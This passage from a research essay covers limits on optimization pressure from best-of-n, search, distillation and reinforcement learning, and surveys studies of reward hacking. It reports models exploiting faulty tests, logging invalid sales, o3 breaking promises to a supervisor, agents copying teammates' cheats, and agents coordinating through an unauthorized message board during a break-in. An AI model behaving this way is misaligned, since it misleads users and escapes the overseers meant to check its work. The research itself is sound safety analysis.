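3. Pick one of these moves at random in proportion to the weights, and repeat.

With exact values, the program is equally likely to add a token or delete one. If the current text is overrated by 10%, the program will have entered it too often. But the weight on deletion is also 10% too high, so the program leaves too often by the same factor, and the two effects cancel. If the program can score finished answers exactly, the distribution of finished answers converges to the target even though the values of partial answers are wrong. The number of moves required grows with the cube of the answer's length in the basic version, and with the square in an improved one.

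Rohatgi and colleagues tested VGB on small tasks. With a trained value function on the three-letter task, it stayed closer to the target than guidance without backtracking, and its advantage grew with length. They also had a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model write test cases for a Python function. The error in the distribution of lengths was 70 with backtracking and 92 without it, and the test cases were about equally varied. The gains generally required more computation.

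These tests measure how closely a program's samples match its target distribution. Backtracking prevents errors in the intermediate scores from building up, but it can't correct errors in the final score. If a reward model gives high scores to finished answers with made-up statistics, VGB will converge to a distribution that favors those answers.

### Beam search with process reward models

A process reward model scores an answer step by step, typically estimating how likely the solution so far is to end in a correct answer. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) first tried one trained on 800,000 human labels of solution steps, but even best-of-n easily exploited it. They suspected the cause was a difference in style, since GPT-4 had written the labeled solutions and they were using PaLM 2. So they had PaLM 2 complete each partial solution several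 times and trained a new reward model to predict how often the completions reached the correct answer.

They then used the scores for beam search, which develops several partial answers at once.

1. Draw N versions of the first step.
2. Score them and keep the top N/M.
3. Draw M versions of the next step for each one kept, which brings the total back to N.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the solutions are complete, for at most 40 rounds.
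5. Add up the scores of all solutions that share a final answer, and return the answer with the highest total.

After T steps, a particular solution can become at most N × M^(T − 1) times as likely. With N = 256, M = 4 and T = 40, that limit is nearly 10^26, compared with 256 for best-of-256. Real searches will usually stay far below it, but it is too high to rule out anything of practical interest.

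On 500 competition mathematics problems, beam search clearly beat best-of-n at small budgets. At larger budgets, up to 256 solutions, its advantage shrank and it often did worse than best-of-n. These are averages, and the results differed between problems, which Snell and colleagues sorted into five groups by how often PaLM 2 solved them.

| Problems | Beam search as the budget grew from 4 to 256 |
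|---|---|
| Easiest two groups | Accuracy fell, while best-of-n showed no such decline |
| Next two groups | Consistently better than best-of-n |
| Hardest group | Little progress with any method |

On easy problems, PaLM 2 already produces many correct solutions, so extra selection mostly favors other features the scorer rates highly. Some of the selected solutions ended in repetitive steps that added nothing, and others were only one or two steps long. On harder problems, correct solutions were too rare for best-of-n to find, but the scores helped PaLM 2 build them. Choosing the search method by difficulty performed as well as best-of-n with as little as a quarter of the computation, not counting the computation needed to estimate difficulty.

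Snell and colleagues also tried a lookahead method, which scores a step by continuing the solution for up to three more steps and using the score at the end. This should give better estimates, but the method generally did worse than the others with the same amount of computation. They attribute this both to the extra computation lookahead requires and to the stronger search exploiting the scorer, but their comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

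These models are old, but scorer quality still matters in newer experiments. Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, ran beam search on 5,975 questions in ten subjects. At width k, the program draws k continuations of each of k partial answers and keeps the k best-scoring results. The two scorers were a process reward model and perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts its own text. The table shows accuracy without selection and the change at width 4.

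| Model | Accuracy without selection | Change with the process reward model | Change with perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7% | +3.4 points | about 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.2% | +6.2 points | −5.4 points |
| Mistral-7B | 42.3% | +8.9 points | −3.9 points |

The gains with the process reward model are the stronger finding. For Llama with perplexity, the standard error was 3.4 points at width 4 and 1.3 points without selection, so a drop of 5.4 points could be due to chance. The experiment doesn't show at what width the process reward model would stop helping. Width 4 already took about a week on one high-end chip for each subject and run.

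Dalal and colleagues explain the difference with a model in which one candidate is right and the rest are wrong. The right one scores higher by Δ on average, and every score has bell-curve noise with standard deviation σ. They predict that search helps up to

1 + e^(Δ²/(2σ²))

candidates and may do harm beyond that. With Δ/σ = 2.33 the limit is about 16 candidates, or width 4.

The formula measures how quickly a noisy scorer becomes unreliable, but it doesn't show that search does harm. When Δ = σ, the limit is only 2.6 candidates, yet with 16 candidates the top-scoring one is still right about 26% of the time, compared with 6% for a random pick. As with best-of-n, selection can do worse than a random pick only if the scorer's errors depend on quality, for instance if it favors fluent but empty steps.

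Particle methods replace beam search's fixed cutoff with random sampling. The program extends each of N partial answers by a step, weights each by its score, and then draws N of them at random, with replacement, in proportion to the weights. Suppose four partial answers have weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. On average, the program keeps 0.4, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.6 copies of them. A beam search that keeps the top two would permanently discard the other two, even if their low scores were errors. Rohatgi and colleagues cite experiments by Puri and colleagues (2025) as evidence that sampling works better than maximizing when step scores are imperfect. But particle methods also select at every step, so small errors can still accumulate unless the weights are consistent from one step to the next.

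### Evolving programs

Evolutionary search repeatedly selects among finished outputs. A language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic evaluator scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting points for further changes. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, searches for algorithms this way.

This kind of search can find things that independent sampling almost never would. Suppose a much faster program needs five changes, each of which appears in 1% of proposals. If the model had to make all five at once, it would succeed about once in 10 billion attempts. If the changes can come in any order and each raises the score a little, a search that keeps each one it finds needs about 230 proposals on average to get all five.

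The same arithmetic applies to exploits. A program might get faster on the evaluator's test inputs by storing their answers, one input at a time. Each stored answer improves the measured speed, so the search can assemble a complete cheat that the model would almost never write in one attempt. An exploit that raises the score only when complete is much harder to reach, because the first four changes don't improve the score.

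With 10 proposals in each of 50 rounds, the cap on how much selection can multiply an outcome's probability is 10^50, so safety depends almost entirely on the evaluator. Checking the final program with a second evaluator that the search never uses helps because the search can't select for that evaluator's errors, but the check will miss any errors the two evaluators share.

### Training a model to imitate best-of-n

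Training a model to produce best-of-n answers directly is a form of distillation, in which one model learns to reproduce the output of a system that uses more compute. If one round of training reproduces the best-of-n distribution exactly, each answer is still at most n times as likely as it was under the original model.

The methods differ mainly in how they measure the remaining gap between the trained model and best-of-n. In BoNBoN, Gui and colleagues draw n answers to each prompt and train on the best and the worst of them. Variational best-of-n, by Amini and colleagues (2024), minimizes the KL divergence of the trained model from the best-of-n distribution. BOND, by Sessa and colleagues, combines this divergence with the KL divergence in the opposite direction. The first discourages answers that best-of-n would rarely give, and the second discourages leaving out answers that it would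 often give. In their summarization experiments, the combination reduced both divergences.

BOND uses the logarithm of an answer's percentile as its reward. Moving from the 1st percentile to the 2nd therefore raises the reward as much as moving from the 50th to the 100th, so the model is rewarded most for avoiding bad answers. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that this makes BOND harder to exploit than ordinary reinforcement learning, but they did not test this with a separate measure of true reward.

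Running k exact rounds of best-of-n is equivalent to best-of-n^k, so repetition removes the limit. Twenty rounds of best-of-2 amount to best-of-1,048,576. Forty rounds have a cap of about 10^12, the same as the search with four candidates at each of 20 steps. Each later round of best-of-2 adds about 0.69 nats of KL divergence.

Sessa and colleagues designed their main algorithm, J-BOND, to work this way. For each prompt, it draws one answer from the model being trained and two from an "anchor", a slowly updated average of the model's earlier versions. It trains the model to imitate the better of the two anchor answers. If the model's own answer scores below both anchor answers, it receives a penalty of ln 16. An answer at the anchor's 50th percentile scores below both a quarter of the time, so its average penalty is ln 2, the negative logarithm of its percentile (0.5).

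The proxy reward leveled off during training with a fixed n of 4, 8 or 16, but kept rising with repeated rounds. In tests on Google's Gemma models, the KL divergence also grew steadily with repeated rounds. The researchers present not having to choose n in advance as an advantage. But n grows for as long as training continues, so the developer still has to decide when to stop.

The factors also multiply across training and use. If a company distills best-of-16 into a model and a customer then runs best-of-64 on it, the cap relative to the original model is 1,024, though the customer may know only about the factor of 64. All these figures assume that the distilled model exactly imitates the process it was trained on.

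### A cap on the whole trajectory

To keep best-of-n's guarantee over many steps, a developer has to limit the product of the factors. The simplest way is to generate complete trajectories without selecting along the way, then choose among them once. This works for written answers, but an agent that sends emails or changes a database can't make 80 full attempts and discard 79 unless it makes them in a simulation first.

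Another way is to divide the cap among the steps. A program could draw five versions of each step, discard the lowest-scoring one and pick at random from the other four. This makes any version of a step at most 1.25 times as likely as it would be without selection, and any 20-step answer at most 87 times as likely. The harmful answer that needs 20 coin-flip choices would appear about once in 15,000 attempts, which is close to the rate for best-of-80. The program would generate only as much text as five complete answers. Repeated selection can therefore stay within a modest cap, as long as each selection is very weak.

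A program that reweights tokens has both the base probability and the new probability of each one. It can keep a running product of the ratios of new to base probability, and switch to unmodified sampling whenever the next token might push the product past a chosen limit, such as 80. This keeps every answer's overall ratio within the limit, however bad the value function is. Blockwise selection and beam search don't provide these ratios directly, because the chance of keeping a step depends on alternatives that the program did not draw.

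When training is repeated, the developer has to measure the cap relative to the original model. If every round selects only from the original model's answers, with a fixed n, and the trained model imitates the selected answers exactly, the cap stays at n. If each round instead selects from the latest trained model's answers, the number of rounds matters as much as n.

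## Reasoning models and the limits on optimization pressure

A developer can cap the optimization pressure on a whole trajectory only by tracking every selection along the way. With a reasoning model, much of the selection happens inside a single sample. Before answering, the model writes a long chain of thought in which it may try several ideas, drop most of them and keep the one that seems to work. One sample may therefore contain as much trial and error as best-of-100.

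This has prompted a worry that test-time compute is becoming uncontrolled optimization pressure. The argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. More test-time compute means stronger selection.
2. The selection targets a flawed proxy, such as a set of unit tests.
3. Nothing caps the selection.
4. Therefore harm grows with compute.

Whether the first and third premises hold depends on how a system spends its compute.

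### Parallel and sequential compute

*Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of scaling. Parallel scaling draws several independent answers, sequential scaling improves an answer step by step, and internal scaling has the model adjust how long it thinks. The last two both use sequential compute, because later text depends on earlier text.

Drawing more samples in parallel makes selection stronger, but each doubling of n adds at most one bit of selection pressure, and no answer can become more than n times as likely as it was in a single draw.

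Sequential compute has no such cap. Suppose a coding task has a faulty test that only a cheat can pass, and each idea the model tries has a hypothetical 1 in 1,000 chance of being the cheat. The search stops when some code passes.

| Search | Chance that it ends with the cheat |
|---|---|
| One idea | 0.1% |
| 30 independent samples | 3% |
| 30 ideas in one chain of thought, where each failure makes the cheat a fifth more likely on the next try | 71% |

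The independent samples stay within the cap of 30 × 0.1% = 3%. The chain of thought exceeds that cap more than twentyfold because each failure changes the distribution of the next idea. Learning from failure also makes sequential reasoning so useful on legitimate problems.

Some evidence suggests that failures make cheating more likely. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test and forbade them to write code just to pass it. When agents could see six teammates' honest attempts fail, 14% cheated, compared with none when they had no earlier attempts to look at.

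A cap still holds relative to the reasoning model. Best-of-16 makes any complete trajectory at most 16 times as likely, however long its chain of thought. The search within the chain of thought is part of the base distribution, so the guarantee depends on how often unselected trajectories cause harm. If a developer samples 10,000 trajectories and finds none harmful, that rate is below 0.03% with 95% confidence, and best-of-16 would then return a harmful trajectory at most 0.48% of the time. The estimate applies only to similar prompts with the same reasoning budget, and only if the model behaves the same in use as in testing.

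Longer reasoning does not always mean stronger selection, either. A model that multiplies two ten-digit numbers step by step writes a lot of text, which makes its answer more accurate, but it doesn't choose among rival answers, so there is no choice for a flawed score to distort. The gains from longer reasoning also run out. *s1* (2025) measured accuracy against the number of thinking tokens and found that, for every method it tested, accuracy eventually leveled off or the method hit a limit on control or context length.

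*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) presents tasks on which models perform worse as they use more compute to reason. It warns that training may unintentionally encourage models to use extra compute in the wrong way. The researchers designed the tasks to produce this decline, so the results show that it can happen but not how often it does.

### What reinforcement learning does to the base

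The second premise, that selection targets a flawed proxy, is false when a sound proof checker tests a correctly stated theorem. But in most chains of thought, the model itself selects which ideas to keep, using criteria learned in training. For reasoning models, that training is increasingly reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can grade. In the lecture *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, Lambert (2026) estimates that, on balance, reinforcement learning now uses more compute than pre-training. Lambert also doubts that a "true base model", with minimal ability to reason step by step, still exists.

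Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring behavior more common, along with anything that tends to accompany it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this with the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology. When training only reweights existing answers, the formula reduces to

change in a trait's average = covariance of the trait with w,

where w is the factor by which training multiplies an answer's probability. Suppose 10% of a model's answers have some trait, and each round of training favors them by a factor of 1.5 over other answers. The share rises to 14% after one round and 86% after ten, even if the reward never mentions the trait.

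The paper tested this on a small simulated policy that stored a separate probability for every action. The reward depended only on a hidden "quality" variable. During training, a trait that correlated positively with quality became more common, and one that correlated negatively became rarer. A trait that no action displayed could not change, just as best-of-n cannot return an answer with zero base probability. This last result may not hold for language models, which share parameters across answers and can generalize to behavior they never sampled in training.

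Reward-seeking, where a model works out what its grader rewards and acts on that, could spread this way. Models might learn this trait because it works on almost any task. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework for the pressures that make traits more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis with a toy model, in which reward-seeking can dominate if training is varied enough, even if it starts out very rare.

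Training on a variety of tasks could favor reward-seeking over tricks that each work on a single task. Suppose one answer in 100 uses such a trick, one in a million uses reward-seeking, and each round of training raises the odds of a successful strategy by 10%. After 200 rounds on one task, both strategies have grown by the same factor, so the trick is still 10,000 times as common. If the 200 rounds cover 100 tasks, each task's trick gets two rounds and grows by 21%, while reward-seeking gets all 200 and grows by a factor of about 190 million. According to Lambert, large training runs now use about a million environments.

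*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) provides the best direct evidence. A reward-seeking model and a well-meaning one behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants, so the researchers trained two copies of the same model on invented documents with opposite messages. In one set, OpenAI's grader rewards finishing the task at all costs and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other set reverses these preferences. Believing the first set should make a model that follows its developers more honest and a reward-seeker less honest.

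They applied this method to early and late versions of OpenAI's o3 from a single training run that had no safety training. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to complete a coding task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty | Ratio of the odds |
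|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 2 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 68 |

A second test, on falsifying records, showed the same widening gap. So did tests of coding style, such as whether the model wrote loops the way the grader supposedly preferred. On average across 14 coding evaluations, the influence of the grader's preferences grew during training, while the model's choices between other authorities, such as users and EU law, changed comparatively little. This makes it less likely that later versions had simply become more responsive to documents in general. The grader's influence clearly grew on two of the four main evaluations, but the results were mixed on the other two.

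*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeats the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and reports that the effect did not replicate. That leaves one positive result and one null result, from models that differ in many ways. Højmark and colleagues also warn that their method took a lot of adjustment to work reliably, so a null result could mean either that the model isn't a reward-seeker or that the documents didn't have their intended effect. For now, it looks like reinforcement learning can produce reward-seeking but doesn't always do so.

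If a model's behavior depends on what it believes the grader rewards, the estimate of the base rate is unreliable. For example, a developer might test the late version of o3 in a setting where the model believes the grader rewards honesty, and find that it breaks 9% of its promises. If users' requests lead it to believe that only completion counts, the rate in use could be nearer 87%. The n-fold cap multiplies the rate in use, so a cap calculated from the measured rate could be far too low. Testing more trajectories in the same setting does not help, because they all come from the wrong distribution.

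### Does test gaming rise with effort, attempts and capability?

Test gaming means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how a program grades the work. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, described models from several developers exploiting bugs in its scoring code or tampering with the task setup. The models showed that they knew users did not want this, and disavowed cheating when asked. They had therefore not cheated because they misunderstood the request, and more time to think about what the user meant might not have prevented it.

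*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested for specification gaming in eight settings. In one, a sales assistant could meet its quota only by logging an invalid sale. In another, a model had to summarize several articles, one of which was missing, and the grading program checked only that a summary was there. Every frontier model tested gamed at least sometimes in most settings.

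To isolate the effect of training, they compared four open models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. Gaming rose in all four, by between 32% and 170%. On average it rose by 301% in coding settings and 43% elsewhere. Part of the increase may reflect greater skill, because the earlier models sometimes got stuck before they had a chance to cheat.

Reasoning effort had a much weaker effect. All six models tested gamed more at high effort than at low effort, but the error bars overlapped for three of them. For Gemini 2.5 Pro and two Claude models, high effort meant 16,000 reasoning tokens and low effort meant 2,480. Longer reasoning can give a model time to reconsider a cheat as well as to find one, and every model had at least one setting in which more reasoning reduced gaming. The two Claude models logged fewer invalid sales when they reasoned longer, while o3 and Gemini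 2.5 Pro logged more. With no reasoning, both Claude models gamed at least as often as at either effort level.

One sentence about how code is scored can affect cheating more than thousands of reasoning tokens. In Vaid's experiments, 7% of GPT-5.6 Luna agents cheated when they worked alone. When the instructions added that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 44% (30 of 68) cheated.

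Extra attempts increase gaming if the check cannot distinguish cheats from honest solutions. As with weak unit tests, more independent attempts at a task don't change the ratio of cheats to honest solutions among those that pass, but they make it more likely that at least one passes. The user therefore receives a cheat more often in cases where the model would otherwise have admitted failure.

The evidence on whether more capable models cheat more is mixed. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) gave models coding tasks they could pass only by cheating, and found that stronger models generally cheated more. Højmark and colleagues cite METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, which recorded the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. But Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model, never cheated in Vaid's experiments. In all 84 cases where it could see a teammate's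 successful cheat, it reported the faulty test instead. Among the models Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested, Grok 4 gamed most and the Claude models least, which suggests that developers' training choices matter at least as much as capability.

Even that ranking may depend on the task. Vaid notes another 2026 study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5 did. A low rate can also mean that a model found the cheat too hard to carry out, but this is unlikely for Claude Opus 5.5 because it identified the faulty test every time.

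Whether harm grows with compute therefore depends on how the compute is used. More reinforcement learning has increased gaming in most of the models that researchers have compared, in some by large amounts. Longer reasoning has increased it slightly on average but reduced it in some settings. More attempts increase it as far as the check allows.

### Agents that read one another's work

The n-fold cap assumes independent draws. A developer who runs 256 agents on a problem gets 256 independent draws only if the agents cannot influence one another, but many systems let agents share and build on one another's work.

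Vaid tested how cheating spreads in such systems, with 17 experiments on about 20,000 agents. Agents could open a record of their teammates' submitted code, labeled with whether an automated check had accepted it. The table shows how often agents cheated, by the number of accepted cheats in the record.

| Model | No cheats | One cheat | Three cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
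| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

In the first experiment, every agent that cheated wrote its own version of the code it had seen, so a search for duplicate text would have missed the connection.

When an AI reviewer read the submissions, it approved only 1 of 172 cheats. But the rejected cheats stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw one went on to cheat. Filtering final answers cannot undo the influence a bad answer has already had on other agents.

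Copying between agents weakens a quantilizer even when it makes no agent more likely to discover a cheat. Suppose a lone agent finds a certain cheat once in 10,000 attempts, and the score ranks it above every honest answer. A developer runs 256 agents and returns one of the 26 highest-scoring answers at random, which is roughly a 0.1-quantilizer. If the agents work independently, the user gets the cheat about once in 1,000 runs, because a single cheat usually competes with 25 honest answers. If the agents read one another's work and nearly all copy the first cheat, the top answers are all the same cheat, so choosing among them at random gives no protection. The user then gets the cheat whenever any agent finds it, or about once in 40 runs.

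But cheating does not always spread. Vaid built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbors, and planted one agent that always cheated. Nothing in these networks was labeled "accepted". On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds, and 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. On the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. When honest agents posted warnings that named the faulty test and the rule, cheating in the networks reached only 12%. In smaller teams with one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

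Keeping agents in separate computing environments does not guarantee their independence. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in an evaluation carried out a several-day break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they coordinated through a shared message board that nobody had authorized. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, puts the number of agents in contact at about 1,200, each in its own sandbox. The agents had also worked together on ways to make the scoring system accept cheats. A cap on optimization pressure calculated by treating them as 1,200 independent draws would not have applied.

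### What would restore a limit

Several measures could bring back a limit like that of best-of-n, each at some cost in capability.

A developer could sample only from a trusted base model, one that has had little or no reinforcement learning, and use extra samples to make up for the lost skill. If the base model solves a problem 5% of the time and the fully trained one 60%, matching the trained model takes only 18 draws, along with a reliable way to recognize a right answer. If the base model succeeds once in a million attempts, the same result takes about 900,000 draws, and a cap that high is too loose to prevent harms that are just as rare.

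Sampling from an earlier model instead of a reasoning model may sacrifice less performance than single-attempt scores suggest. *MS-TTRL* (2026) cites earlier studies in which reinforcement learning with checkable rewards made models more likely to succeed on one attempt but less likely to succeed at least once in many attempts. Training may concentrate probability on a narrower set of successful approaches. On some problems, an earlier model given enough draws might therefore find solutions that the trained model no longer produces.

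Another option is to keep the reinforcement learning but improve its result by changing the model's tendencies beforehand. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* studies how these initial tendencies shape the outcome, and describes "rich-get-richer" dynamics. The calculation with the 1.5-fold advantage shows a similar pattern, since one round adds 4 percentage points to a trait that starts at 10%, but only 0.05 points to one that starts at 0.1%. Making bad tendencies rare before reinforcement learning therefore delays their growth but doesn't permanently protect against it.

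*Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to remove cheating that a model has already learned. Penalizing the cheats that a monitor detects can teach a model to cheat in ways that the monitor misses. The proposed method instead directs whatever the model learns from detected cheats into a separate set of parameters, which the developer deletes after training. In experiments, the method also prevented cheats that the monitor could not detect, and the models still learned the intended task. The experiments used only small models and simple monitors, so the method's drawbacks for a frontier model are unknown.

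The developer fixes the number of draws, n, in advance and keeps the draws independent. If the score comes from a reward model, this limit may sacrifice little performance. In the earlier example of a gold-score curve, best-of-100 achieved 94% of the peak gain. The loss is much larger when success is rare and a program can check it, because extra draws keep solving more problems.

Independent agents cannot read one another's work, so they repeat the same mistakes and cannot share discoveries. Starting each task with a fresh agent is a partial measure. In Vaid's experiments, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the rate was 39%, close to the 32% for agents that had never seen a cheat.

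A limit on thinking tokens restricts the length of a search, and *s1* includes a "control" score for how reliably a method stays within such a limit. But 10,000 tokens might contain one long calculation or 100 abandoned ideas, so a token limit, unlike a limit on draws, does not cap how likely an answer can become.

Selecting only once, among finished attempts, keeps the cap from compounding but gives up the chance to correct errors early. Suppose a task has 20 steps and the model gets each one right 80% of the time. A complete attempt succeeds 1.2% of the time. A system that checks each step reliably and allows one retry per step succeeds 44% of the time, and writes at most twice as much text as one complete attempt. Reaching 44% by choosing among complete attempts takes about 50 of them, which is at least 25 times as much text as the step-checking system writes. The cap is then 50, relative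 to a base that still includes whatever search the model does in its own chain of thought.

When several companies select in turn from the same model's answers, a shared log could record how many bits of selection each stage applies. Choosing among n independent draws applies at most log₂(n) bits.

| Stage | Selection | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Model imitates best-of-16 | 4 |
| The company's service | Best-of-8 | 3 |
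| A customer's own software | Best-of-64 | 6 |
| Total | At most 8,192-fold | 13 |

If a harmful answer had a probability of one in a million before the first stage, its probability after the last could be at most 0.8%. No single company in the chain could calculate this limit from its own records.

*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) defines a test-time compute budget that can include the number of samples, reasoning steps, search depth, rounds of verification and tool calls. Only the samples convert directly into bits, and only if they are independent. Reinforcement learning is even harder to log. Lambert mentions a run with more than 100 million sampled attempts, and since each update changes the model that produces the next attempts, no simple count gives a useful cap. A developer could log the KL divergence from the earlier model, but a modest divergence could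 still let a rare harm become common. The log would therefore have to start after reinforcement learning, with a harm rate that the developer has measured and has reason to trust.

Enforcing a limit reduces capability, while keeping the log has almost no effect on it. A developer who starts with a harm rate of one in a million and will accept one in 1,000 can apply about 10 bits of optimization. If imitating best-of-16 uses four of them, the remaining six allow customers at most 64 samples per question. Even with a perfect checker, a problem that the resulting model solves once in 10,000 attempts would then go unsolved more than 99% of the time.
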